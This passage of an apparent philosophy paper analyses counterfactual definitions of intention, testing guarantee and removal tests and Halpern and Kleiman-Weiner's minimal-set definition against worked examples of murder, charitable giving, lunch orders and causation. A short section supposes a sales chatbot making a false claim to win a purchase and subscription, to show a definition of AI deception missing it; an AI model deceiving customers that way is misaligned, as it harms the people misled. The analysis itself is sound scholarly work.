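# Overdetermined and preempted reasons in counterfactual definitions of intention

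## Testing intention by guaranteeing the outcome

Under a counterfactual definition of intention, what an agent intends depends on what the agent would have done had things been different. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, Alice would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Such definitions run into difficulty when an agent has more reasons than necessary to act. If one reason were removed, the agent would still act for the others, so no single reason seems to matter. Philosophers of causation face the same difficulty when an event has more causes than necessary. They call it overdetermination when several sufficient causes operate together, and preemption when one cause produces the event but another would have produced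 it if the first had not.

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating three uses of the word "intention". Someone who means to go to Glasgow tomorrow but has done nothing about it yet has a bare intention. Buying the ticket is an intentional action. If the traveller is going in order to visit an aunt, that is a further intention. Counterfactual definitions cover only further intentions, the ends for which somebody acts. Much of criminal law depends on them. Burglary in English law, for example, is entering a building as a trespasser with intent to commit one of several other offences. An intruder with that intent is a burglar even if stopped before committing any of them, so the court has to work out why the intruder entered.

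An agent may expect an act to have outcomes that are not part of its purpose. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man who pumps water into a house's supply, knowing that it will poison the people inside. When asked about the poisoning, he says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By his account, it is a foreseen side effect and not part of why he pumps, although Anscombe goes on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome, from indirect intent, which also includes the almost certain side effects of what the agent wanted. Ward and colleagues set out to define direct intent.

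### A causal model with an agent in it

Causal models make the "would have" in these definitions exact. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its causes. In Ward and colleagues' first example of a side effect, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Three variables are enough to model this: F for the fire, M for the money and C for the loss of the car, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equations are M = F and C = F. They depend on background conditions outside Bob's control, such as whether the insurer is solvent and where Alice has parked. A *setting* is one complete way for those conditions to turn out. Given a setting and Bob's choice, the equations determine everything else.

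The equations run in one direction only. M = F means that the fire brings in the money, not that money from another source would start a fire. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, explains the asymmetry with a fireplace. Fire produces both light and heat, so anyone who sees light in the hearth can expect heat too. But if someone produces the light without a fire, no heat comes with it. This is an *intervention*. In the model, an intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a value set from outside. The variable's usual causes no longer determine it, but its effects still follow.

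Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over the possible settings and equations, and its utilities as numbers that measure how good the agent considers each complete outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. Judging intention requires using the agent's own beliefs, even when they are false. Ward and colleagues repeat an old example of a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Because the driver did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle, he did not run his uncle over in order to kill him.

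### The guarantee test and the removal test

Ward and colleagues begin from what may be called the *guarantee test*: an agent intends an outcome if an alternative act would be at least as good for the agent once that outcome was certain to follow from it too. The guarantee is an intervention. Write a for the act, a′ for the alternative, O for the outcome variable and u for expected utility. The agent intends the value that a gives to O if

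u(a) ≤ u(a′, with O set to the value it has under a).

The wording has spread to work on deception by AI systems. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it to exclude accidental misleading from the definition of deception.

The *removal test* supposes the opposite, that the act would fail to produce the outcome. If the agent would not have acted in that case, the agent intends the outcome. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, applies the test to someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine. The coin buys an espresso, leaves the customer one coin poorer and uses up some water and electricity. The customer would probably still pay if the machine used no water or electricity, but would not pay if it made no coffee. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a similar test from legal writing, in which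 an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the agent consider the action a failure.

Bob's case has no figures, so suppose that the insurance money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage is worth −3, and his mild regret about Alice's car is worth −1. Burning the garage then has a total value of 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, and leaving it alone has a value of 0.

| Supposition | Burn | Leave | Does Bob intend the outcome in question? |
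|---|---|---|---|
| Things as they are | 6 | 0 | (he burns the garage) |
| The money comes either way | 6 | 10 | Yes, the money |
| The car's destruction comes either way | 6 | −1 | No, not the car's destruction |
| The fire brings no money | −4 | 0 | Yes, the money |
| The fire spares the car | 7 | 0 | No, not the car's destruction |

The two middle suppositions, in which something happens either way, are guarantees, and the last two are removals. They agree, and it follows from the definitions that they nearly always will when utilities simply add up and the outcome would not occur without the act. Let v be the value of the outcome and r the net value of everything else about the act. With the outcome guaranteed, the agent compares v + r for acting with v for not acting. With the outcome removed, the comparison is between r and 0. In both cases the agent gives up the act if r is negative,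 so both tests come down to whether the rest of the act would be worth doing by itself. (They can differ at r = 0, where the agent is indifferent.)

The guarantee and removal tests can give different answers when the utility of two outcomes together is not the sum of their separate utilities. Suppose someone drives across town to buy a pair of skis and has no use for one ski alone. If the driver were guaranteed the left ski at home, the trip would be as worthwhile as before, so by the guarantee test the driver does not intend to get the left ski. But the trip would be pointless if the shop had only the right ski, so by the removal test the driver does intend to get the left one. The removal test gives the more natural answer here. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's informal version, in which the agent would not have acted had the act made no difference to the outcome, fits either test, since an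 act can make no difference because the outcome will happen anyway or because it won't happen at all. Their formal definition uses the guarantee test and is based on minimal sets of outcomes that remove the motive when guaranteed together.

Both readings come from section 22 of Anscombe's book, which is about doing P in order that Q should happen. Compagno quotes two remarks from it that contradict such an intention. "But Q won't happen, even if you do P" corresponds to the removal test, and "but it will happen whether you do P or not" corresponds to the guarantee test. Compagno's fireplace example also illustrates the second remark. People who light fires for warmth don't light them in summer, when the room is already warm.

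Anscombe's claim, however, is weaker than either test. Her summary of the section is that an agent cannot accept that Q won't follow from P and still be doing P in order that Q. Somebody who comes to accept this must therefore give up that intention, but need not give up P. A man who walks to the station to meet a friend and to buy a newspaper can learn that the friend's train is not running, give up the intention of meeting the friend, and keep walking to buy the newspaper. The tests check whether the agent would drop the act, rather than the intention, because a model can predict the act and an observer can see it. The answer is the same for an agent with a single reason, but an agent with a spare reason can drop an intention and keep the act.

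### Overdetermined and preempted causes

The usual legal test for causes, the but-for test, has the same form as the removal test. One event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks strike it at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. The shattering is then overdetermined. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by the but-for test neither throw is a cause. Andreas and Günther remark in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that surely nobody wants to call the shattering uncaused.

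In another version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's story, Suzy throws a rock and shatters the bottle, while Billy, waiting with his own rock, would have thrown it if she hadn't. This is preemption, and the but-for test fails again because the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. The failure is worse than when the rocks strike together, because here it is clear that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. In the simultaneous case, one might hesitate over whether to call each throw a cause. The philosopher David Lewis held that either both throws were causes or neither was, and he left that choice to be settled by the best general theory.

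Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event, that is meant to deal with both patterns. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the version in current use, which has three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, it must be possible to prevent the effect by changing the cause while holding some other facts (possibly none) as they actually were. Third, no smaller part of the cause may meet the first two conditions. The third condition is needed because a cause can combine several facts. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

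When Billy is waiting to throw if Suzy doesn't, we hold fixed the fact that he did not throw. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock stays in his hand, even though he would have thrown it, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. When the two rocks strike together, holding facts fixed doesn't help, because Billy did throw and his rock breaks the bottle whatever Suzy does. The bottle survives only if both throws are changed, so the pair is the cause and each throw is *part of a cause*. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed suppositions contrary to fact about the other thrower, which made each throw a cause in its own right. Halpern sees some merit in both results. The newer version at least distinguishes a forest fire that needed both a lightning strike and a dropped match, where each is a cause, from a fire that either would have started alone, where each is part of a cause.

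The result can depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another variant, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, this case is modelled exactly like the one in which the rocks strike together, and Suzy's throw is again only part of a cause. To get the right answer, that her throw is itself a cause, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole.

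Andreas and Günther object to holding facts fixed in this way. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit, so the supposition combines things that could not have happened together. They also point out that, on the simplest theory that does this, it yields causes where there are none. Suppose a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. If we hold fixed that the boulder is rolling at her but suppose that it never came loose, she does not duck and is hit, so the boulder's coming loose counts as a cause of her escaping unhurt. The objection has merit, and no version of the definition has ended the dispute. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, complains that even the exact meaning of the two terms tends to remain unclear. Halpern's version is still commonly used. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for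 Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), for example, builds on it and treats preemption and overdetermination as the two patterns to test a theory against.

### From causes to reasons

The patterns carry over from events to acts if the agent's preference for the act replaces the broken bottle and the outcomes the agent wants replace the throws. Reasons are *overdetermined* when two or more wanted outcomes are each enough to motivate the act. Suppose that the fire would also clear a plot on which Bob has long wanted to build, and that either the money or the plot would be enough reason to burn the garage. If the money were certain to come anyway, Bob would still burn the garage for the plot, and vice versa. He would also still burn it if either outcome were removed, because the other would remain. By both tests, then, Bob intends neither outcome, even though each is enough to motivate him.

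In a case of *preemption*, Bob has only the money in mind. If his policy had lapsed, he would have looked for another advantage in a fire, remembered the plot and burned the garage for that. By the removal test, he does not intend to get the money, since he would have started the fire without it. Yet the money is his only reason for acting. It corresponds to Suzy, the actual cause, while the plot is the backup, like Billy.

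Holding fixed that Billy doesn't throw gave the right result in Suzy's case. Doing the same for Bob would mean holding fixed that the plot did not move him, which requires the model to have a variable for which reason did. Bob's beliefs and utilities don't include one. His utilities assign one value to the money and another to the plot, and these can stay the same whether both reasons moved him or only one did.

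## Why the simple tests find no intention when reasons are redundant

### Louis, Rufus and Sibella

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a murder to show what is wrong with the simple tests. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Sibella is going to have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, going to jail is worth −200, and he doesn't care whether Sibella dies. The utilities add up, so Louis ends up with −100 if Rufus dies and he goes to jail. He would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. The simple tests therefore correctly find that he intends to kill Rufus and does not intend to kill Sibella.

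In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. (The original has Louis gaining 50 "if Louis dies", which should be "if Rufus dies".) Intuitively, he now intends both deaths. But suppose he learns that the bomb will make no difference to Rufus, because Rufus is about to die of a heart attack or is wearing a bomb-proof vest. Louis plants it anyway, since it will still kill Sibella. He would also plant it if it made no difference to Sibella, since it would still kill Rufus. By the simple tests, he therefore intends neither death. The example defeats both tests because the heart attack guarantees Rufus's death and the vest prevents it.

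Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an intended act separately. The agent must perform it, have some alternative, and expect at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. Planting the bomb meets that definition. On the simple tests, then, Louis plants the bomb intentionally but intends none of the results.

The example does not give a probability of jail, and the result depends on it. Suppose planting the bomb carries a 10% risk of jail, which lowers its expected value to Louis by 20, from 100 to 80. If Rufus is going to have a heart attack, leaving the bomb at home is worth only 50. If Rufus is wearing the vest, planting the bomb is worth 50 − 20 = 30, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Louis plants the bomb in both cases, so the tests fail to detect his intention.

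At a 30% risk, the expected penalty from jail is 60, so planting the bomb is worth only 40 to Louis. With the heart attack, he would stay at home, because that is worth 50. With the vest, he would also stay at home, because planting the bomb would be worth 50 − 60 = −10. The tests therefore correctly show that Louis intends Rufus's death and, by the same calculation, Sibella's. The tests start to work when the risk passes 25%, where the expected penalty equals the value of one death. Above 50%, he would not plant the bomb.

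Louis wants the same two deaths just as much at 10% as at 30%. The only difference is that at 10% he is more likely to get away with it, but under the simple tests this difference means that he intends neither death.

When utilities add up, as they do here, an outcome passes both tests if it is worth at least as much as the act's surplus, the amount by which the act beats the alternative. Without such an outcome, the act would no longer beat the alternative. Each death is worth 50, so it passes at a 30% risk of jail, where the surplus is 40, but fails at 10%, where the surplus is 80. Each extra reason adds to the surplus, so every other reason must be worth more to pass.

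The two versions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper disagree when the outcome is worth exactly as much as the surplus. If Louis wants only Rufus dead and runs no risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100, and so is staying at home while Rufus dies of a heart attack. The full version requires only that the alternative be as good as the act, so Louis intends the death. The conference version requires the alternative to be better, so he does not. If planting the bomb has any disadvantage, however small, staying at home is better and Louis intends the death under both versions.

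### Three reasons for one donation

With two equal reasons, the tests fail when each is enough for the act. A case with three reasons shows that the tests can also fail when the agent doesn't have several reasons that are each enough.

Ward and colleagues describe a donor, Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to have her friends think well of her and to get the tax deduction. She would rather keep the money than donate for only one of these benefits. The charity also adds her to its newsletter list, which is a side effect. Ward and colleagues give no figures, so suppose the donation costs Alice 3, the three benefits are worth the same amount to her, and the newsletter is worth nothing.

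If each benefit is worth 1.2, the donation brings Alice 3.6 at a cost of 3, leaving a surplus of 0.6. Without the tax deduction she would get only 2.4, so she would keep the money. The same is true of the other two benefits, so by both tests she intends all three.

Suppose a donation costs a woman 3 and brings her three benefits worth 2 each: a tax deduction, the good opinion of her friends, and helping others. Any two benefits are worth 4, so she would still donate without the third, and no benefit is necessary. No benefit is sufficient either, because 2 is less than the cost. By both tests, she intends none of them.

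If each benefit is worth 4, any one of them would be enough for her to donate. The surplus is 9, so she again intends none of them according to the simple tests.

The test therefore fails because Alice's reasons are *redundant*, meaning that she can do without any one of them. This can happen because each reason is sufficient alone, as at 4, or because any two of the three are sufficient together, as at 2. Her reasons are overdetermined only at 4. She can also do without the newsletter, so the tests classify the tax deduction, or even helping people, the same way as the newsletter. They separate reasons from side effects only when none of the agent's reasons is redundant.

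This distinction disappears when there are only two reasons, because removing one leaves only the other. The agent can then do without the first exactly when the second is sufficient. The murder case has only two victims, so it cannot show that redundancy is the broader problem.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Ward and colleagues instead say that the simple test covers situations in which the outcome gives the agent a sufficient reason to prefer the act, and that Alice's donation is a problem because one reason alone may be insufficient. The figures above contradict this. The test is right about all three benefits at 1.2 each, when none is sufficient, and wrong about all three at 4 each, when every one is sufficient. An outcome passes the test if it is necessary, whether or not it is sufficient. Ward and colleagues' description is correct for an agent with a single reason, such as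 someone who waters plants only to make them grow, because that reason is both necessary and sufficient.

"Sufficient" might also mean that guaranteeing the outcome is enough to end the agent's preference for the act. This reading does describe the test, but it makes a "sufficient reason" a necessary one, because if guaranteeing the outcome ends the preference, the preference depended on that outcome.

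Alice's example also leaves open whether two benefits would be enough for her, which determines whether she is a counterexample to the simple test. She would keep the money if she got only one benefit, which rules out a value of 4 but is consistent with both 1.2 and 2.

The same description leads Ward and colleagues to a doubtful inference about a system trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the system, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for heading there, but the result shows only that it was not a necessary reason. A system with two goals, the coin and the end of the level, each a sufficient reason to run there, would also have carried on. The system ignored coins in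 other places too, which is separate evidence against its having both goals.

American courts face the question of necessary and sufficient reasons when an employer has both a lawful and an unlawful motive. Verstein, in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (2018), measures the strength of each motive on a scale where 1 is enough to produce the act. In his example of an overdetermined act, Doreen blocks an employee's promotion because the employee is brusque and a woman, and either motive alone would have been enough. In his example of a hybrid, Felicia acts against an employee because of his absences and his ethnicity, but would have overlooked either one alone.

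In age discrimination and retaliation cases, courts apply the but-for test to motives, so the plaintiff wins only if the defendant would have acted differently without the bad motive. If a court applied this test to both employers, Felicia would lose and Doreen would win, although Doreen's prejudice is stronger. Her prejudice was enough to block the promotion by itself, but so was her lawful motive. Verstein points out that even a tiny motive can be decisive if the other motive is almost enough by itself. Verstein (2019), in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, calls the wide acceptance of the but-for standard the most important failure in this area of law.

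Verstein's scheme sorts motives into two kinds, those the law accepts and those that count against the defendant, so it does not cover the case where Alice's reasons weigh 2 each and none is necessary or sufficient. A footnote does mention three equal motives, but each is a but-for motive, as when Alice's reasons weigh 1.2 each.

Some recent work still uses the guarantee test without repairing it. Under the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, a system deceives someone only if it intentionally causes that person's decision or action. A sales chatbot might make a false claim that leads a customer to buy a product and take out a subscription, when either result alone would be enough for the chatbot to prefer making the claim. If the purchase were guaranteed, the chatbot would still make the claim to get the subscription, and vice versa. By this test it causes neither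 decision intentionally, so the definition groups its false claim with honest mistakes. The paper assesses intent at the level of design, by whether an outcome is the reason for the system's architecture, but a developer who wants both results also has redundant reasons.

Measures of causal responsibility can have the same gap. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores agents moving through a shared space by how much each restricts what another can do. In one scenario, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, and together they leave it no feasible move. Each scores zero for restricting the third, because if either had made its default move instead, the other would still have caused a collision. The paper treats this as a limit of a measure meant for individuals and recommends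 measuring group responsibility in such cases.

### When the values of outcomes do not add up

So far we have assumed that the value of two outcomes together is the sum of their separate values. Verstein also assumes this to keep the explanation simple, but allows that people may not weigh their motives by strict addition. Without this assumption, the guarantee and removal tests can disagree.

Take an act that costs c and has two outcomes, X and Y. If X is guaranteed, the agent has X already, and the act is worth doing only if adding Y to X is worth more than c. If X is removed, the act is worth doing only if Y by itself is worth more than c. Apart from ties, then:

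- X passes the guarantee test if (value of X and Y together) − (value of X alone) ≤ c.
- X passes the removal test if (value of Y alone) ≤ c.

When values add up, Y is worth the same with or without X, and the two conditions are identical.

Outcomes are *substitutes* when either meets the same need. Suppose a hungry customer orders a set lunch of soup and a pie. Either dish would be filling enough, so having one or both is worth 10, and the lunch costs 1. If a colleague is bringing soup anyway, the customer has no reason to order, since going without the lunch is worth 10 and ordering it is worth 9. By the guarantee test, the customer therefore intends to get the soup and, by the same reasoning, the pie. But if the kitchen runs out of soup, the customer would still order, because the pie alone makes the lunch worth 9. By the removal test, the customer therefore intends to get neither dish,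 which leaves the order without a purpose.

One could object that the customer only wants to stop being hungry and has no intention about either dish in particular. If the model includes a variable for hunger, both tests find that the customer intends to satisfy it, because the customer would not pay for lunch if the hunger were going to pass anyway or if no lunch could satisfy it. But this only helps if the modeller includes hunger as a separate outcome.

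Outcomes are *complements* when the agent needs both, like the left and right skis in the earlier example, where the removal test succeeded and the guarantee test failed. Suppose the pair is worth 10, one ski alone is worth nothing, and the drive to the shop costs 1.

The table compares the two tests on all these cases. "Guaranteed" and "removed" refer to any one of the outcomes the agent wants. An outcome passes the guarantee test if the value in the third column is at least as large as the value in the second, and the removal test if the value in the fourth column is 0 or less.

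| Case | Acting, as things are | Not acting, one outcome guaranteed | Acting, one outcome removed | Intended by the guarantee test? | Intended by the removal test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis: one death worth 100, 10% risk of jail | 80 | 100 | −20 | Yes | Yes |
| Louis: two deaths worth 50 each, 10% risk | 80 | 50 | 30 | No | No |
| Louis: two deaths worth 50 each, 30% risk | 40 | 50 | −10 | Yes | Yes |
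| Alice: three benefits worth 1.2 each | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Alice: three benefits worth 2 each | 3 | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| Alice: three benefits worth 4 each | 9 | 4 | 5 | No | No |
| Lunch: either dish is enough | 9 | 10 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Lunch: the second dish adds 5 | 14 | 10 | 9 | No | No |
| Skis: only the pair is any use | 9 | 0 | −1 | No | Yes |

The second lunch is for a customer who would enjoy both dishes, so one dish is worth 10 and both together are worth 15. The dishes still partly replace each other, but the second dish now adds 5, which is more than the lunch costs, so the guarantee test fails too. The guarantee test works on substitutes only if the second outcome adds no more than the act costs.

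Without additivity, the verdicts also depend on values that are hard to establish. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a plane owner who plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, the passengers' deaths have some negative value, and the alternative, a shopping trip, is worth 1. Guaranteeing the payout makes shopping worth 101, which is more than the bombing is worth, so the owner counts as intending to collect the money. But this requires a value for a payout without an explosion, which cannot happen in the model. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the 100 in that case and, if so, whether the utilities already contain causal information.

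The guarantee test's verdict can depend on what an insurance payout for an intact plane would be worth to the owner. Suppose it would be worthless, perhaps because the insurer would soon take it back. The payout and the explosion are then complements, like the two skis. With only the payout guaranteed, shopping is still worth 1, so the owner goes ahead with the bombing. By the guarantee test, the owner no longer intends to collect the insurance, although the values of all outcomes that could actually happen are unchanged.

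Where the tests disagree, counting an outcome as intended if it passes either one would give the right answers for the skis and for the customer who needs only one dish, but it would not help with Louis at a 10% risk of jail or Alice at 2 or 4 each, because their outcomes fail both tests. Both tests change one outcome at a time, and these agents always have enough reasons left to act the same way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by guaranteeing several outcomes together.

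## Minimal sets of outcomes that together remove the motive

Louis would still plant his bomb if only one of the two deaths were certain to happen anyway, but he would have no reason to if both were. The repaired definitions therefore use sets of outcomes that would remove the agent's motive if all of them were certain to happen without the act. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to such a set and the set would not remove the motive without every outcome in it.

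### Removing nodes from an influence diagram

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues gave an early version in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). They use influence diagrams, which are causal graphs whose nodes stand for decisions, states of the world and amounts of utility. They first work out the policy with the highest expected utility. Then they take the best outcome the agent can foresee under that policy, weighting each outcome's utility by its probability. To separate out the side effects this outcome includes, they look for a minimal subset of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. The nodes in that subset, with their foreseen values, are the agent's intention.

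In the main example, Hank can switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a side track with one. He still throws the switch if we remove the nodes for the one person, but not if we remove the nodes for the five. He therefore intends to save the five and does not intend to kill the one.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also asked 100 people about eleven versions of the story, with strangers or Hank's brother on the tracks. Participants said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. The model's predictions for these and related questions correlated with the answers at 0.97. This is good evidence that a counterfactual account can match ordinary judgments of intention, but not evidence about minimal sets, because everyone on a track was a single source of utility in the model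 and a single group in the questions, so Hank never had several separate reasons.

Removing a node is also ambiguous, since other nodes may depend on its value. Ashton points out this ambiguity and instead forbids a node from taking its foreseen value, then checks whether the best policy changes. This test is clearer, but it checks one node at a time, so at a 10% risk of jail it again misses both deaths that Louis wants.

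### Definition 4.4

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner carry the idea over to causal models, and they guarantee outcomes instead of removing nodes. Let O be one or more outcome variables, and a the act. By their Definition 4.4, the agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set of variables O′, containing O, that meets two conditions:

(a) EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ as under a)

(b) EU(a) > max EU(a′, with O\* as under a), for every strict subset O\* of O′

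EU is expected utility. The maximum is over the acts a′ in the *reference set*, the alternatives to which we compare a. In this section the only alternative is not to act. Written out, the right-hand side of (a) is

max Σ Pr(s) · u(the world that follows in s if the agent does a′ and the variables in O′ take the values they would have had under a).

The sum runs over every combination s of equations and background conditions that the agent considers possible.

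Guaranteeing an outcome means making it happen in exactly the cases where the act would have caused it. If Louis's bomb goes off only half the time, Rufus dies only in the cases where the bomb would have killed him. Making his death certain would guarantee too much, because Louis might then stay at home just because Rufus was more likely to die.

The larger set O′ is what deals with redundant reasons. To find out whether Louis intends Rufus's death, we may guarantee Sibella's death along with it. Condition (a) then requires the alternative to be at least as good as the act. The inequality is weak because an agent who could have everything worth having without acting might be indifferent, and would still have lost the motive. (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues get a similar effect by charging the agent a small cost for departing from the default.)

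Condition (b), the minimality clause, requires that the agent still strictly prefer the act no matter which smaller part of O′ is guaranteed. The empty set is one of those parts, so the agent must strictly prefer the act even when nothing is guaranteed. An agent who is indifferent between acting and not acting therefore intends no outcome, even though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would still count the act as intended.

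Definition 4.4 specifies only which variables the agent intends to affect. A surgeon who operates on a lung cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition that requires the intended value to be the best of those the agent thinks the act could produce.

Ward and colleagues express the same repair in terms of outcomes. Their Definition 2 says that an agent intends outcomes o if they belong to some set of outcomes y such that guaranteeing y under another act would make that act just as good, but guaranteeing any proper subset of y would not. The two definitions agree when there is only one alternative act and no uncertainty, and the examples below apply to both.

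### Louis, Alice and the newsletter

At a 10% risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 80 to Louis. Staying at home is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed and 100 if both are. Guaranteeing both deaths would remove his motive, but guaranteeing only one would not, so the pair is a *minimal set* and Louis intends each death. At a 30% risk, the bomb is worth only 40 to him, so one guaranteed death is enough to keep him at home, and there are two minimal sets with one death in each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write of "the minimal set", but their definition requires only that there be at least one, so Louis still intends both deaths and his intentions no longer depend on the risk of jail.

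Alice's donation costs her 3 and brings three equal benefits. The table shows what keeping the money would be worth to her if some of those benefits were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed without donating | Benefits of 1.2 (donating is worth 0.6) | Benefits of 2 (donating is worth 3) | Benefits of 4 (donating is worth 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One benefit | 1.2, minimal | 2 | 4 |
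| Two benefits | 2.4 | 4, minimal | 8 |
| All three benefits | 3.6 | 6 | 12, minimal |

In each column, a set removes Alice's motive if its figure is at least the value of donating, and the smallest such sets are minimal. Every benefit belongs to a minimal set in every column, so she intends all three whether they are worth 1.2, 2 or 4.

The newsletter is worth nothing to her. Suppose the tax deduction and her friends' good opinion are worth 2 each, and we guarantee both along with the newsletter. She would keep the money, so this set meets condition (a). But she would also keep it if we guaranteed only the other two, so the set is not minimal. The same is true of any other set that meets condition (a) and includes the newsletter. Without the minimality clause, every consequence of the donation would count as intended, because guaranteeing all of them always removes the motive.

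When Ashton restates Definition 4.4, condition (b) covers only the smaller sets that still contain the outcome being tested. To test the newsletter, we would start from a set that contains it and drop other outcomes until we could drop no more. We would never try dropping the newsletter itself, so it would count as intended. In Ashton's plane example, the payout and the passengers' deaths together remove the owner's motive, but the deaths alone do not, so the restated condition implies that the owner directly intends to kill the passengers. Ashton concludes the opposite. The original condition avoids this result because it also covers the payout alone, which removes the motive.

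Definition 4.4 also gives the expected answers when the values of outcomes are not additive. The skier who needs both skis would stay at home only if both were guaranteed, so the pair is a minimal set. The customer who needs only one dish would not order if either were guaranteed, so the soup and the pie are each a minimal set. The customer who would enjoy both dishes would order unless both were guaranteed, so the two dishes form one minimal set. In all three cases, the agent intends each item.

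### When an outcome belongs to a minimal set

When benefits add up, the definition implies a simpler way to tell which outcomes are intended, though neither Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner nor Ward and colleagues state it.

Suppose an act costs c and has several benefits, none of them worth less than 0 and none of them a cause of another. Not acting costs nothing and brings none of them. Write v(S) for the total value of a collection of benefits S, and suppose that all the benefits together are worth more than c, so that the agent acts. Then an outcome o belongs to some minimal set exactly when there is a collection S of the *other* benefits such that

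v(S) ≤ c < v(S) + v(o).

An outcome o is *pivotal* if some set of the agent's other reasons would not be enough for the act without o but would be enough with it.

To prove this, let V be the total value of the benefits. Acting is worth V − c, and not acting is worth v(Y) if the outcomes in a set Y are guaranteed. So Y removes the motive when V − c ≤ v(Y), that is, when the benefits outside Y are worth at most c.

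Suppose first that o belongs to a minimal set Y, and let S be the benefits outside Y. Since Y removes the motive, v(S) ≤ c. Since Y is minimal, moving o from Y to S restores the motive, so v(S) + v(o) > c and o is pivotal.

Now suppose that o is pivotal because of some collection S. We add benefits other than o to S, one at a time, until adding any other would raise its total above c. Let Y be everything outside the enlarged S. Y contains o and removes the motive. Moving any one benefit from Y to S would raise the total of S above c. This holds for o because adding o to the original S would already have done so, and for the others because we stopped only when none could be added. Moving several benefits would raise the total at least as high, since no benefit is negative. Y is therefore a minimal set that contains o.

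An outcome worth nothing can never raise a total from c or below to above c, so the newsletter is in no minimal set. Unwelcome side effects aren't in one either. If a set containing a side effect removes the motive, the set without it removes the motive more easily, because the alternative no longer includes the side effect. We can therefore count unwelcome side effects as part of the cost, as with Louis's risk of jail. At a 10% risk, his cost is 20, and Rufus's death is pivotal with no other reasons, since 0 ≤ 20 < 50. At 30%, the cost is 60, and Rufus's death is pivotal when added to Sibella's, since 50 ≤ 60 < 100.

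### Sufficient sets, swing voters and parts of causes

Lawyers know this condition from the NESS test of causation, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits the test to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on work by Hart and Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's account. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, find the underlying idea earlier, in Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill, who both thought of a cause as a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect and contains nothing unnecessary.

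If we replace the effect in the NESS test with the agent's preference for the act, we get the pivotal condition. The collection S together with o is sufficient for the preference, and o is necessary for that sufficiency because S alone is not enough. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test, which works only when there is no overdetermination, as a corollary of their broader criterion. The guarantee test is related to Definition 4.4 in the same way. When none of an agent's reasons is redundant, each one is a minimal set by itself, so there is no need to guarantee several together.

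The minimal sets in Definition 4.4 are not, however, the sufficient sets of the NESS test. A sufficient set is enough to make the agent act, while a minimal set is enough to stop the agent from acting once it is guaranteed. The two tend to vary in opposite directions:

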